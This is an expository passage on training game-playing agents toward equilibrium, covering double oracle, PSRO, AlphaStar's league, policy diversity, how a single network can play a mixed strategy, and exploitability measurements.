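The algorithm must also stop, because every round that doesn't end the run adds a new strategy to at least one pool, and each player has finitely many pure strategies. At worst, the pools come to contain all of them, and the restricted game is then the full game.

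Rock-paper-scissors is an example of this worst case. If both players start with rock, the run goes as follows:

| Pool | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Lowest exploitability of any mixture from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | always rock | 1 | 1 |
| rock, paper | always paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| rock, paper, scissors | equal mix | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the example from the first section, where scissors beats the restricted equilibrium every time. With the same pool, the players would be safer playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, because an opponent could then win at most 1/3 of a point per game on average. But they couldn't work this out from the payoffs between rock and paper without knowing about scissors.

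Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the value in the last column "population exploitability". It can't rise as the pool grows, because every earlier mixture remains available.

In many games, double oracle can find an equilibrium using only a small part of the available strategies. In one version of the robot problem, the opponent had 328 possible sensor placements, and double oracle found an equilibrium in 47 rounds, which took about 8 seconds. Solving the whole game as one linear program took 104 seconds.

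### From exact responses to trained ones

In a large game, nobody can search all strategies for a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search with deep reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It works like this:

1. Start with one policy per player, such as uniformly random play.
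2. Play the pool's policies against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
3. Use a "meta-solver" to turn the table into a mixture over each player's pool.
4. For each player, train a new network against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures, with a fresh draw for every game. The opponents no longer change, so any method for training a single agent will do.
5. Add the new networks to the pools and return to step 2.

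The choice of meta-solver determines the training method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the naive self-play that cycled through rock, paper and scissors. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues also tried solvers that keep every policy in the mixture with some minimum probability, because a policy trained only against the equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations that the mixture never reaches.

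The guarantee for double oracle weakens when responses are approximate. If training always finds a response within $\delta$ of the best possible payoff, and the run stops when neither player's new policy improves on the restricted equilibrium, then each player could gain at most $\delta$ by deviating, so exploitability is at most $\delta$. But nobody knows $\delta$ for a deep network, so the fact that a run has stopped doesn't show that it is near an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the pool contains rock and paper and training fails to discover scissors, the run stops at "always paper".

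Failures like this are likely when a good response takes many coordinated steps. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. It does worse if it starts building air units without knowing how to use them, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of actions needed to build them and use them well. The agent can therefore appear to have no better response even though one exists that it hasn't found.

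Lanctot and colleagues found that their agents' exploitability levelled off above zero in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. They suggest this is partly because their method mixes whole policies, while poker requires accurate mixing at individual decisions deep in the game.

### How many policies a pool may need

Double oracle can take exponentially long even with exact best responses. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which both players pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if that number is exactly one higher. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number.

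Suppose both pools start with 0. The best response is 1, which earns 2 points, whereas any higher number earns only 1. Once 1 is in the pools, the restricted equilibrium is for both players to play 1, and the best response to that is 2. The pools therefore grow by one number per round, and exploitability stays at 2, its maximum, until they include the highest number. A random start doesn't help much, because the expected number of rounds still grows in proportion to $n$.

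The number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of digits when players choose their number one binary digit at a time, without seeing the opponent's digits. The game needs only a few states per digit to track who is ahead, but $k$ digits can express $2^k$ numbers. With 30 digits and a start at 0, double oracle takes more than a billion rounds to find an equilibrium that is simple to describe.

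The restricted equilibrium and the best responses in this game are unique in every round, so the result doesn't depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. Zhang and Sandholm's other exponential bounds for equilibria with few strategies do depend on tie-breaking. Without the bonus for winning by one, for example, every higher number is an equally good response. Always choosing the next number up is still exponentially slow, but choosing at random would roughly halve the remaining distance each time.

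For ordinary zero-sum game trees, their bound assumes that the algorithm makes the worst possible choice whenever it has a choice. They also mention two variants of double oracle that need a number of rounds only polynomial in the size of the tree. They report that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough for strong play.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no meta-solver can avoid the slow cases if it uses only the payoffs between pool members. For every such solver and every $N$, they construct a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy to the pool, even with exact best responses. The slow progress comes from the solver's limited information, since a solver given the whole game could reach an equilibrium that mixes $S$ strategies in at most $S+2$ rounds.

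Their method, Global PSRO, tests candidates using opponents from outside the pool before adding one. It trains the candidates as responses to several different mixtures, most of them random. For each candidate, it then estimates how low population exploitability would be if that candidate joined the pool. To make the estimate, it trains an opponent against the enlarged pool while an algorithm adjusts the pool's mixture to reduce the opponent's payoff. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent from that test.

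In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability was 0.046 after about 154 million steps, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with a Nash solver and 0.132 for the best competing method. These estimates come from a trained opponent, so the true values may be higher. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, PSRO with a Nash solver did slightly better than Global PSRO. The convergence proof for Global PSRO again assumes exact best responses.

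### AlphaStar's league

To build DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of them to a league, a pool of opponents that grew to almost 900 players. All the agents started from a network trained to imitate human players. There were three types of agent, which differed mainly in their opponents.

DeepMind intended to use the main agents, one for each of the game's three races. Self-play made up 35% of their games, and another 50% were against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat, or were more self-play if there were no such opponents.

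The three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. If they won less than 20% of the time, they also practised against earlier versions of those agents. A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then started again from the imitation network. This gave the main agents new attacks to defend against.

The six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. They played against all past players, and each had a 25% chance of starting again whenever it added a copy to the league.

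To choose among past players, the league used prioritised fictitious self-play. Agent $A$ met opponent $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1-P(A\text{ beats }B)\big)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates games on the hardest opponents. If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time and $p=2$, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. Uniform sampling would waste many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. It would also let the agent neglect a rare strategy that beats it every time.

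This rule differs from double oracle, and the double oracle proof does not apply to it. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose all three strategies are in the pool, $p=2$, and a tie counts as half a win. An agent that plays scissors meets rock 80% of the time and scissors 20%, so its best response is paper. It then meets mostly scissors and switches to rock. If every update is a full switch to a best response, the agent cycles forever, even though its pool contains every strategy the equilibrium uses.

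Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) present a related method in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*. They train several pairs of agents, and each agent learns from the hardest current opponent in the population. They prove that the agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in convex-concave games, where a player's payoff has no misleading local optima, but they note that neural networks need not satisfy this assumption.

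Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league separately, on one map and with only one race. In one comparison, they changed how main agents chose their opponents. Elo, a rating calculated from game results, measured strength against a fixed set of test agents:

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, chosen uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
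| Past players, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current agent, half harder past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced agents almost as strong as the combination did, but they lost the ability to beat some of their predecessors. This weakness barely affected their Elo ratings, because Elo averages over opponents.

Vinyals and colleagues then added exploiters. The main agents' Elo rose from 1,540 without them to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both types. When leagues played each other, each using its equilibrium mixture of players, performance rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The exploiters helped, but both measures used opponents from DeepMind's training runs, so they couldn't reveal a weakness that none of those opponents had found.

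Later work suggests that such weaknesses existed. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. League training also depends on scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a similar league that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. Its agents showed little strategic variety after five days.

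### The case for diversity

The argument for training against varied opponents starts from the difference between transitive and cyclic games. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the payoff of $v$ against $w$ is $f(v)-f(w)$. An agent that improves against one opponent in such a game improves against all of them, so self-play works well. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins and losses cancel out across all agents.

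They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic game. The two parts are easy to compute for a finite set of agents. Each agent's rating is its average payoff against all of them. The transitive part of a payoff is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the rest is cyclic. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that lost 1 point to each of the others, rock, paper and scissors would each average 1/4 and the new option −3/4. The difference of 1 accounts for all of the new option's losses, so the cyclic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

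But the split depends on which agents one includes. With only rock and paper, paper averages 1/2 and rock −1/2, and the difference between these averages accounts for every result. The game therefore looks like a pure contest of skill, with rock as the weaker player. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that it is always possible that an agent that appears dominated is part of a cycle involving agents not yet in the pool.

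"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" proposes judging a population by how much of the game it covers. Each policy has a row of payoffs against the others, and the "gamescape" is the set of all mixtures of these rows. The paper introduces rectified Nash response, a version of PSRO that enlarges the gamescape by encouraging each agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses. In two games about dividing limited resources between contests, this method did better than PSRO with an ordinary Nash solver, and both did much better than self-play.

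Ignoring weaknesses can also make training miss an equilibrium. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option that beats each of the others, but for only 0.3 points instead of the usual 1. In equilibrium, both players always choose it. If the pool holds an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, an ordinary best-response search finds the fourth option, since it earns 0.3 and the others average 0. But if a new policy gets credit only for its wins, rock scores 1/3 for beating scissors, with no deduction for losing to paper. Because 1/3 is more than 0.3, the search never adds the fourth option.

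*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) proves that adding a best response trained with its diversity bonus always enlarges the gamescape. However, a larger gamescape doesn't imply lower exploitability. In Zhang and Sandholm's number game, each number added to the pool adds a new row of payoffs, but every mixture of the pool's numbers loses every game to the highest number until the pool contains it.

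*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that there is also no agreed measure of diversity. Policies can differ in how they behave or in which opponents they beat. Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with a method that rewards new policies for behaving differently from the pool. Global PSRO reached lower population exploitability in every larger game they tested, which suggests that rewarding difference for its own sake is not a reliable way to lower exploitability. Adding a diversity bonus to Global PSRO helped in Leduc poker but had little or inconsistent effect elsewhere.

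### Do real games look like spinning tops?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest why pools might work better in the games people play than in the worst cases. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that skill level beat each other in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is very wide, and the top narrows again because style matters less near perfect play. A pool would then have to be large at middle skill levels but could be small near the top.

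Many games can be proved to have a wide middle. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through its moves while both sides can still win or lose. Then $2^n$ strategies can each announce a different number through their opening moves. When two of them meet, they look up their numbers in a table that lists the winner of each pairing, then cooperate to produce that result. The table can contain any set of results, including one long cycle in which each strategy beats the next. Czarnecki and colleagues estimate that Go allows at least 1,000 bits, which would give it a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies belong in the middle because they lose some games on purpose.

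Czarnecki and colleagues study an idealised layered game in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Training repeatedly replaces one member of a fixed-size pool with a new strategy that beats the entire pool. If the pool contains a whole layer, the new strategy must come from a higher layer, because no strategy beats every member of its own layer. They prove that this process converges if the pool is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies.

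That condition is hard to meet. The $2^{1000}$ strategies in the Go example form a cycle, and a cycle can't cross layers, so they are all in one layer, which is too large for any pool to hold. The theorem can help only if training starts above the wide part. Imitating people may provide such a start, as it did for AlphaStar, because people rarely lose on purpose.

The upper layers are also probably not narrow. If an exploiter beats a strong agent, which beats a third player, which beats the exploiter, the three form a cycle and belong to the same layer. In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million such cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The same game can therefore look almost free of cycles or full of them, depending on whether the sample includes specialists that are strong against some opponents and weak against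 others.

Czarnecki and colleagues report the spinning-top shape in samples of strategies from nine games. That supports the hypothesis for the kinds of strategies they sampled, but an attacker who wants to exploit one agent doesn't need a strategy that is good in general.

### What an equilibrium over trained policies shows

PSRO's use of a payoff table is an example of empirical game-theoretic analysis, which the computer scientist Michael Wellman helped develop for markets and auctions too complicated to solve directly. Researchers choose a set of strategies, simulate games between them, and analyse the table of average payoffs as if it were the game. They may then add strategies and repeat.

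The table contains sampling errors, but these are easy to bound. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that all $N$ entries are within $\epsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ when each rests on

$$m\ge\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

independent games. A symmetric game with 100 policies has 4,950 different pairings. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, each pairing needs about 9,800 games, or 48 million in total.

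An equilibrium of the estimated table is then close to an equilibrium of the true restricted game. At worst, the table overstates the equilibrium mixture's payoff by 0.05 and understates an alternative's payoff by 0.05, so a player can gain at most 0.1 by switching to other policies in the pool. Karl Tuyls and others published bounds of this kind in 2018.

These bounds don't cover policies outside the pool. Suppose researchers simulate rock against paper 48 million times. They will know the payoff perfectly, but the table's equilibrium will still be "always paper" because more simulations don't add scissors to the table.

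The table, like an attack by an exploiter, can establish only a lower bound on exploitability. The equilibrium of AlphaStar's league put most of its weight on recent players, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that training wasn't cycling. This shows that the newer players held up well against the older ones, but it doesn't show that they were close to an equilibrium of StarCraft.

### When the solver has to choose

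In general-sum games, a restricted game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the meta-solver has to select one. If both pools in the driving game contain "keep left" and "keep right", the restricted game is the full game. The run then stops at whichever of the three equilibria the solver returns, even if it is the one where each driver chooses a side by coin toss.

The starting policy can also decide the outcome. If both drivers start with "keep left", the best response is to keep left, so the run stops immediately and "keep right" never enters the pool.

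Luke Marris and others proposed in 2021 that the solver should compute a correlated equilibrium instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light is an example. For a given payoff table, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear, so in general-sum games it is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Developers can also add a criterion for choosing among correlated equilibria.

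The criterion can greatly affect payoffs, however. In the driving game, choosing the highest total payoff guarantees that the drivers match, but doesn't determine which side they drive on. Choosing the most evenly spread distribution gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, the same as the coin toss. Both criteria select valid correlated equilibria, but the first averages 1 per driver and the second −4.5. If the chosen distribution relies on a shared signal, the players also need that signal after training.

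A pool can still make agents less dependent on the particular agents they trained with. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with light beams. On one map, pairs of independent learners earned a combined 20.2 points when they had trained together but 5.7 with agents from other runs, a loss of 72%. Agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO earned 18.7 when they had trained together and 15.9 with agents from other runs, a loss of 15%. Varied opponents made the policies more general, but this test does not show that they were in equilibrium.

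### Is the pool necessary?

Recent PSRO variants are mostly designed to produce better responses or to produce them with fewer resources. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate policies, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play needed for training.

A more basic criticism is that a well-tuned learner may not need a pool. Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient methods with simple regularisation matched or outperformed PSRO in games small enough to measure exploitability. Straka, Lisý and Schmid tested the idea in an online strategy game with hidden information in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a network only against its current self, without past opponents or human data, and rewarded it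 only for winning. A bonus for random play kept it from settling on narrow strategies too early.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent topped the public two-player Generals.io rankings for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This is good evidence that reaching superhuman strength in such a game doesn't require a league. It is much weaker evidence about equilibrium, because in AlphaStar's tests self-play could produce high ratings while the agent forgot how to beat earlier versions. We can't tell from the rankings whether Generals.io has fewer strategic cycles than StarCraft, the regularisation prevented such forgetting, or the agent has weaknesses that its opponents haven't found.

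## Can one deployed network play a mixed equilibrium?

The guarantees for fictitious play, no-regret learning and double oracle all concern a mixture of policies, but developers usually want to release one network. In principle, a single network can play exactly like the mixture. However, its probabilities are hard to get right in situations that some of the policies in the mixture rarely reach.

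### Drawing once per game or at every decision

A player can randomise by drawing a complete policy before the game and following it to the end. This is how a pool of networks plays its equilibrium mixture. A player can also draw an action separately at each decision, as a network does when it outputs a probability for each action. Game theorists call this a behaviour strategy.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixture of policies has an equivalent behaviour strategy if the player has perfect recall, which means remembering everything it knew and did at its earlier moves. The two are equivalent in that they lead to each position with the same probability, whatever the other players do, so they earn the same against every opponent and are equally exploitable. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that Kuhn also proved the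 converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixture has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall.

Converting a mixture of policies into an equivalent behaviour strategy requires weighting each policy's action probabilities at a decision by how often the player reaches that decision using that policy. Suppose a player first goes left or right, and after going left chooses A or B. One policy always goes left and then plays A. Another goes left a tenth of the time and then plays B. The player picks one of the two with equal probability before each game. In 100 games, the player will on average go left and play A 50 times, go left and play B 5 times, and go right 45 times. The equivalent behaviour strategy therefore goes left with probability 0.55 and then plays A with probability 50/55, or about 0.91. An unweighted average at the second decision would give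 A a probability of 0.5, and the player would then go left and play B in 27.5% of games instead of 5%.

In general, let $w_k$ be the probability of drawing policy $\pi_k$, and let $x_k(s)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi_k$ gives to the player's own actions on the way to situation $s$. The equivalent behaviour strategy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(s)}.$$

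By Bayes' rule, each policy's weight in this formula is the probability that the player drew it, given the player's moves so far. The formula leaves out chance events and the opponents' moves because their probabilities are the same for every policy in the mixture. CFR weights its average strategy the same way.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes that Kuhn's theorem fails without perfect recall. Suppose a player chooses A or B twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. If the player picks both actions in a single random draw before the game, they can play A twice in half of all games and B twice in the other half. A player who draws each action separately can't do this, because the second draw can't depend on the first. If both draws are 50–50, the two choices differ in half of all games.

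This matters because many networks receive only a summary of the past. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes Ataraxos, a program that plays the hidden-information board game Stratego and receives the history of the game as selected features. If such a summary omits some of the player's own earlier choices, the network may be unable to compute the weights $x_k(s)$, however long it trains.

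### Keeping every network

The most direct way to play a mixture is to store all of its networks. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes a version of CFR that trains a network to estimate regrets in every iteration, then trains another at the end to approximate the average strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) drops that final network. The program saves the regret network from every iteration, draws one at the start of each game, favoring later iterations, and uses it until the game ends.

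Reach weighting then happens automatically, because a policy that rarely goes left rarely reaches the choice between A and B. Steinberger proved that this method plays exactly the average strategy if the regret networks are exact, and that an opponent can't tell from the play whether the program drew one network or computed the average at each decision. To compute the average, the program runs the stored networks on all of the player's earlier decisions in the game and applies the formula above. In poker, this typically takes a few seconds per decision.

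Small networks take little storage. Steinberger calculates that 25,000 copies of a poker network with just under 100,000 parameters would fit in 10 gigabytes. The Generals.io network of Straka and colleagues has about 15 million parameters, so a copy from each of 39,000 iterations would take about 2.4 terabytes. Keeping only a random sample of the networks saves space, but in Leduc poker it made exploitability level off and oscillate, even with 1,000 networks.

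Steinberger also tested how the final averaging network affects play by using the same regret networks with and without it. The version without it was less exploitable in Leduc and won head-to-head matches in a much larger poker game. In the larger game, the two versions' action probabilities differed on average by a total of 0.012 at the start of a hand and 0.175 after five actions. Play reaches these later situations less often, so the averaging network has fewer examples to learn from.

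### Learning the average from examples

When storing every network is impractical, one network can learn to imitate the mixture. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) showed that the training examples should come from whole games, each played by a policy drawn from the mixture. In the example above, 1,000 games with each policy would produce 1,000 examples of A after left and about 100 of B. A network trained on these examples to predict the player's action will give A a probability of 0.91, so nobody has to compute the weights.

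Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, turned this into a deep learning method called neural fictitious self-play, or NFSP. Each agent has a best-response network and an average network, and training works as follows:

1. Before each game, the agent decides at random which network to follow. It follows the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise.
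2. The agent stores what happens in a memory of recent play and uses it to train the best-response network by Q-learning. Its opponents mostly follow their own average networks, so this approximates the best response that fictitious play calls for.
3. In games where it follows the best-response network, the agent also stores each situation and the action it chose in a separate memory of its own behaviour.
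4. The average network learns to predict the actions in that separate memory.

The memory of past behaviour has limited room but must represent the whole run, so NFSP uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for $M$ examples is full, the $n$th example enters with probability $M/n$ and overwrites a random older one, which gives every example so far the same chance of being in the memory. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent examples, training in Leduc diverged. Reservoir sampling is still used for this purpose, for example in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025).

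A network trained by imitation can misrepresent the average strategy even if it fits its examples perfectly. Steinberger proved that this can happen when memory is finite or when each iteration uses a finite number of games. Heinrich and colleagues' result also requires the opponents in the recorded games to try every action with some probability. Otherwise the examples omit some situations, and the network has to extrapolate to them. An opponent looking for a weakness can steer the game into those situations.

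### Fitting a population into one network

The same approach works for a PSRO pool or a league. Developers can draw a policy from the equilibrium mixture for each game, record its actions, and train a new network to reproduce them, a technique called distillation.

A single network can also represent the whole population without averaging its members. Neural population learning (NeuPL), which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, trains one network with an extra input that specifies which member of the population to play. If the program draws this input at random before each game and keeps it fixed until the game ends, it plays a mixture of the members' strategies.

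With AlphaStar, DeepMind first played matches with a mixture of league agents and later entered single networks on the public ranking system. By Kuhn's theorem, a single network with enough memory could have played like the mixture. But the single networks were main agents from the league, and DeepMind had not trained them to imitate the league's equilibrium mixture. Even if that mixture had been hard to exploit, the individual networks might not have been. A single agent has the same weaknesses in every game, whereas an opponent facing a mixture doesn't know in advance which agent's weaknesses to target.

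### Averaging weights

Straka and colleagues deployed a different kind of average. During training, they kept a moving average $\bar\theta$ of the network's weights $\theta$, updated once per iteration:

$$\bar\theta_t=0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t.$$

This covers roughly the last 1,000 iterations and needs no extra network training.

Averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. For example, suppose a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, plays heads in matching pennies with probability $1/(1+e^{-ab})$. It plays heads 98% of the time both when $a=b=2$ and when $a=b=-2$. Averaging these two strategies still gives 98% heads, but averaging the weights gives $a=b=0$, and the network then plays heads 50% of the time.

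Networks from neighbouring iterations are usually much more alike, so averaging their weights may come close to averaging their outputs. But the moving average still lacks reach weighting, because it gives an iteration the same weight in every situation, however rarely that iteration's policy would reach it. It also gives little weight to early training, whereas the convergence theorems apply to an average over the whole run.

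Straka and colleagues used three large training runs to test whether the moving average helped. Every 1,000 iterations, up to iteration 39,000, the averaged network played 500 games against the current network. The averaged network was weaker for the first few thousand iterations, while the nearly random early weights still made up much of the average. From iteration 4,000 onwards, it was stronger at every checkpoint of every run, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to scoring about 59%. By iteration 39,000, its lead had shrunk to 32 points, or about 55%.

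*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports a similar comparison for Stratego, with three seeds. Against a fixed opponent, the averaged networks did at least as well as the current ones, and their strength varied less between seeds.

Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and that it may also preserve good replies to strategies the current network no longer meets in self-play. Only the second reason has much to do with equilibrium. Weight averaging also helps in ordinary supervised learning, where there is no opponent. The shrinking lead fits the first reason, because the learning rate fell during training, which made later updates smaller. Neither experiment measured exploitability, so a network that beats the current one 55% of the time could be just as exploitable.

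### Always taking the likeliest action

Developers must also decide whether the released network should sample its actions from the probabilities it assigns them or always take the most probable one. Optimal play in perfect-information games such as chess and Go never requires randomising, so a network that plays them optimally loses nothing by being deterministic. But if a deterministic network plays imperfectly, an opponent who finds one winning sequence of moves can repeat it in every game.

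In games with hidden information, always choosing the most likely action can remove a necessary part of a strategy. Suppose a pot contains 1 chip, and player 1 has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability. Player 1 can bet half a chip or check, and player 2 can call a bet or fold. In equilibrium, player 1 bets every winning hand and bluffs with a third of the losing ones, player 2 calls two thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 0.67 chips on average. If player 1 always takes its most likely action, it never bluffs. Player 2 can then fold to every bet, reducing player 1's average to 0.5. If player 2 instead always takes its most likely action, it calls every bet, and player 1 can win 0.75 on average by never bluffing.

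Heinrich and Silver found that an ordinary deep Q-learning agent, which learns a deterministic strategy, was highly exploitable in Leduc poker. A network trained to imitate the agent's average behaviour did not approach equilibrium either. They attribute this to the agent's narrow and repetitive experience, which came only from its latest strategy and some random exploration.

In limit Texas hold'em, NFSP's average network did better when it always took its most probable action than when it drew actions at random according to its probabilities. Against SmooCT, one of the top programs in a 2014 poker competition, it lost about 20 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand with the first method and about 50 with the second. Always taking the most probable action probably helped because it eliminates many small mistakes, and a program that doesn't look for patterns doesn't exploit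 the missing randomness. A match against such a program therefore can't show whether deterministic play is safe against opponents that do look for patterns.

Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, with R-NaD. As a compromise, it sets very small action probabilities to zero and rescales the rest before each move. This is useful because networks normally give every legal action some probability, including blunders. If the blunders have a combined probability of 1% per move, the network will blunder at least once in 87% of games in which it makes 200 moves.

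The cut-off has to be low, because equilibrium play may require rare actions. In the rock-paper-scissors variant where rock's win is worth 10 points, equilibrium play uses rock and scissors 1/12 of the time each. A 10% cut-off would remove both, leaving a player that always chooses paper and loses every game to an opponent that always chooses scissors.

Ataraxos draws both its starting arrangement of pieces and its moves at random, but opponents can still exploit it if the probabilities it samples from are too lopsided. Its developers found that reducing regularisation too quickly in training made the policy much less random and often easy to exploit.

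### Facing an opponent who studies the policy

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe even if the opponent knows all its probabilities, as long as the opponent can't predict the random draws. The draws therefore have to be fresh in every game. If a program starts each game with the same random seed, its strategy is effectively deterministic. If it draws one policy from a mixture and keeps it for a whole match, the opponent has time to work out which policy it drew.

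A frozen policy that is not an equilibrium strategy has the same weaknesses every time it plays. Suppose a released network plays heads in matching pennies 55% of the time. After about 400 rounds, an opponent can be fairly confident that the network favours heads and then win an average of 0.1 per round for as long as the network stays in use. A network's biases are harder to find in a large game, but every match provides more evidence about the same policy. If the developers publish the weights, the opponent can train an exploiter against the network in millions of private matches.

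Matches test this only if the opponents know they can look for repeatable weaknesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* notes that DeepNash's opponents on a Stratego website in 2022 didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. For the main test of Ataraxos, the researchers told their human opponent that the program would not adapt, and spread 20 games over three weeks so he could prepare between them. Straka and colleagues kept the same Generals.io network on the public rankings for two months, during which one top player faced it 249 times. An exploiter can play far more games than that in training.

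## How close does deep self-play get where exploitability can be computed?

If a game is small enough, researchers can calculate a best response instead of training an exploiter. They fix the opponent's policy, work out what each of the player's possible sequences of actions would earn against it, then go backwards from the end of the game and pick the best action at every information set. Evaluating the sequences takes most of the time in large games, and efficient code for it is hard to write, so most papers had calculated best responses only in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that does the calculation in less than two minutes per pair of policies in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets.

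The larger games test how well a network generalizes. In Leduc, a network sees the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for them. In the largest of the five games, a 10-million-step training run can reach at most 37% of the information sets, so the network also has to play well in situations it never saw in training.

### Seven thousand training runs

One of the games is Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and make higher and higher claims about all the dice until someone challenges. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and of 3×3 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In these four, players can't see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell finds out and chooses again or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn.

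Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods, which many researchers had dismissed for such games, only needed better tuning. They tested magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, one of the most widely used methods in deep reinforcement learning) and a PPO variant called phasic policy gradient. They compared these with NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER, a deep-learning version of CFR.

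For each game and algorithm, the study tested 50 random settings with three seeds each, then retrained the five best settings with ten new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best settings in a large search usually owe part of their scores to luck. In total, the study took 7,000 runs and over 345,000 hours of processor time.

The three policy gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was rarely competitive, and ESCHER never was.

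A win counts 1 and a loss −1 in these games, so exploitability is what a best response would win per game on average if it alternated seats, and 1 is the worst possible value. Magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. Since Hex has no draws, an opponent who wins 0.20 per game wins 60% of games. PSRO's figures for the four board games were far higher:

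| Game | Information sets | Value for player 1 | PSRO, median setting | PSRO, best tenth of settings | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 or less | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.75 or less | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.79 or less | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.80 or less | 0.0004 |

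The last column gives results for a tabular solver that traverses the whole game 512 times. It gets hundreds of times closer to equilibrium than the best deep methods.

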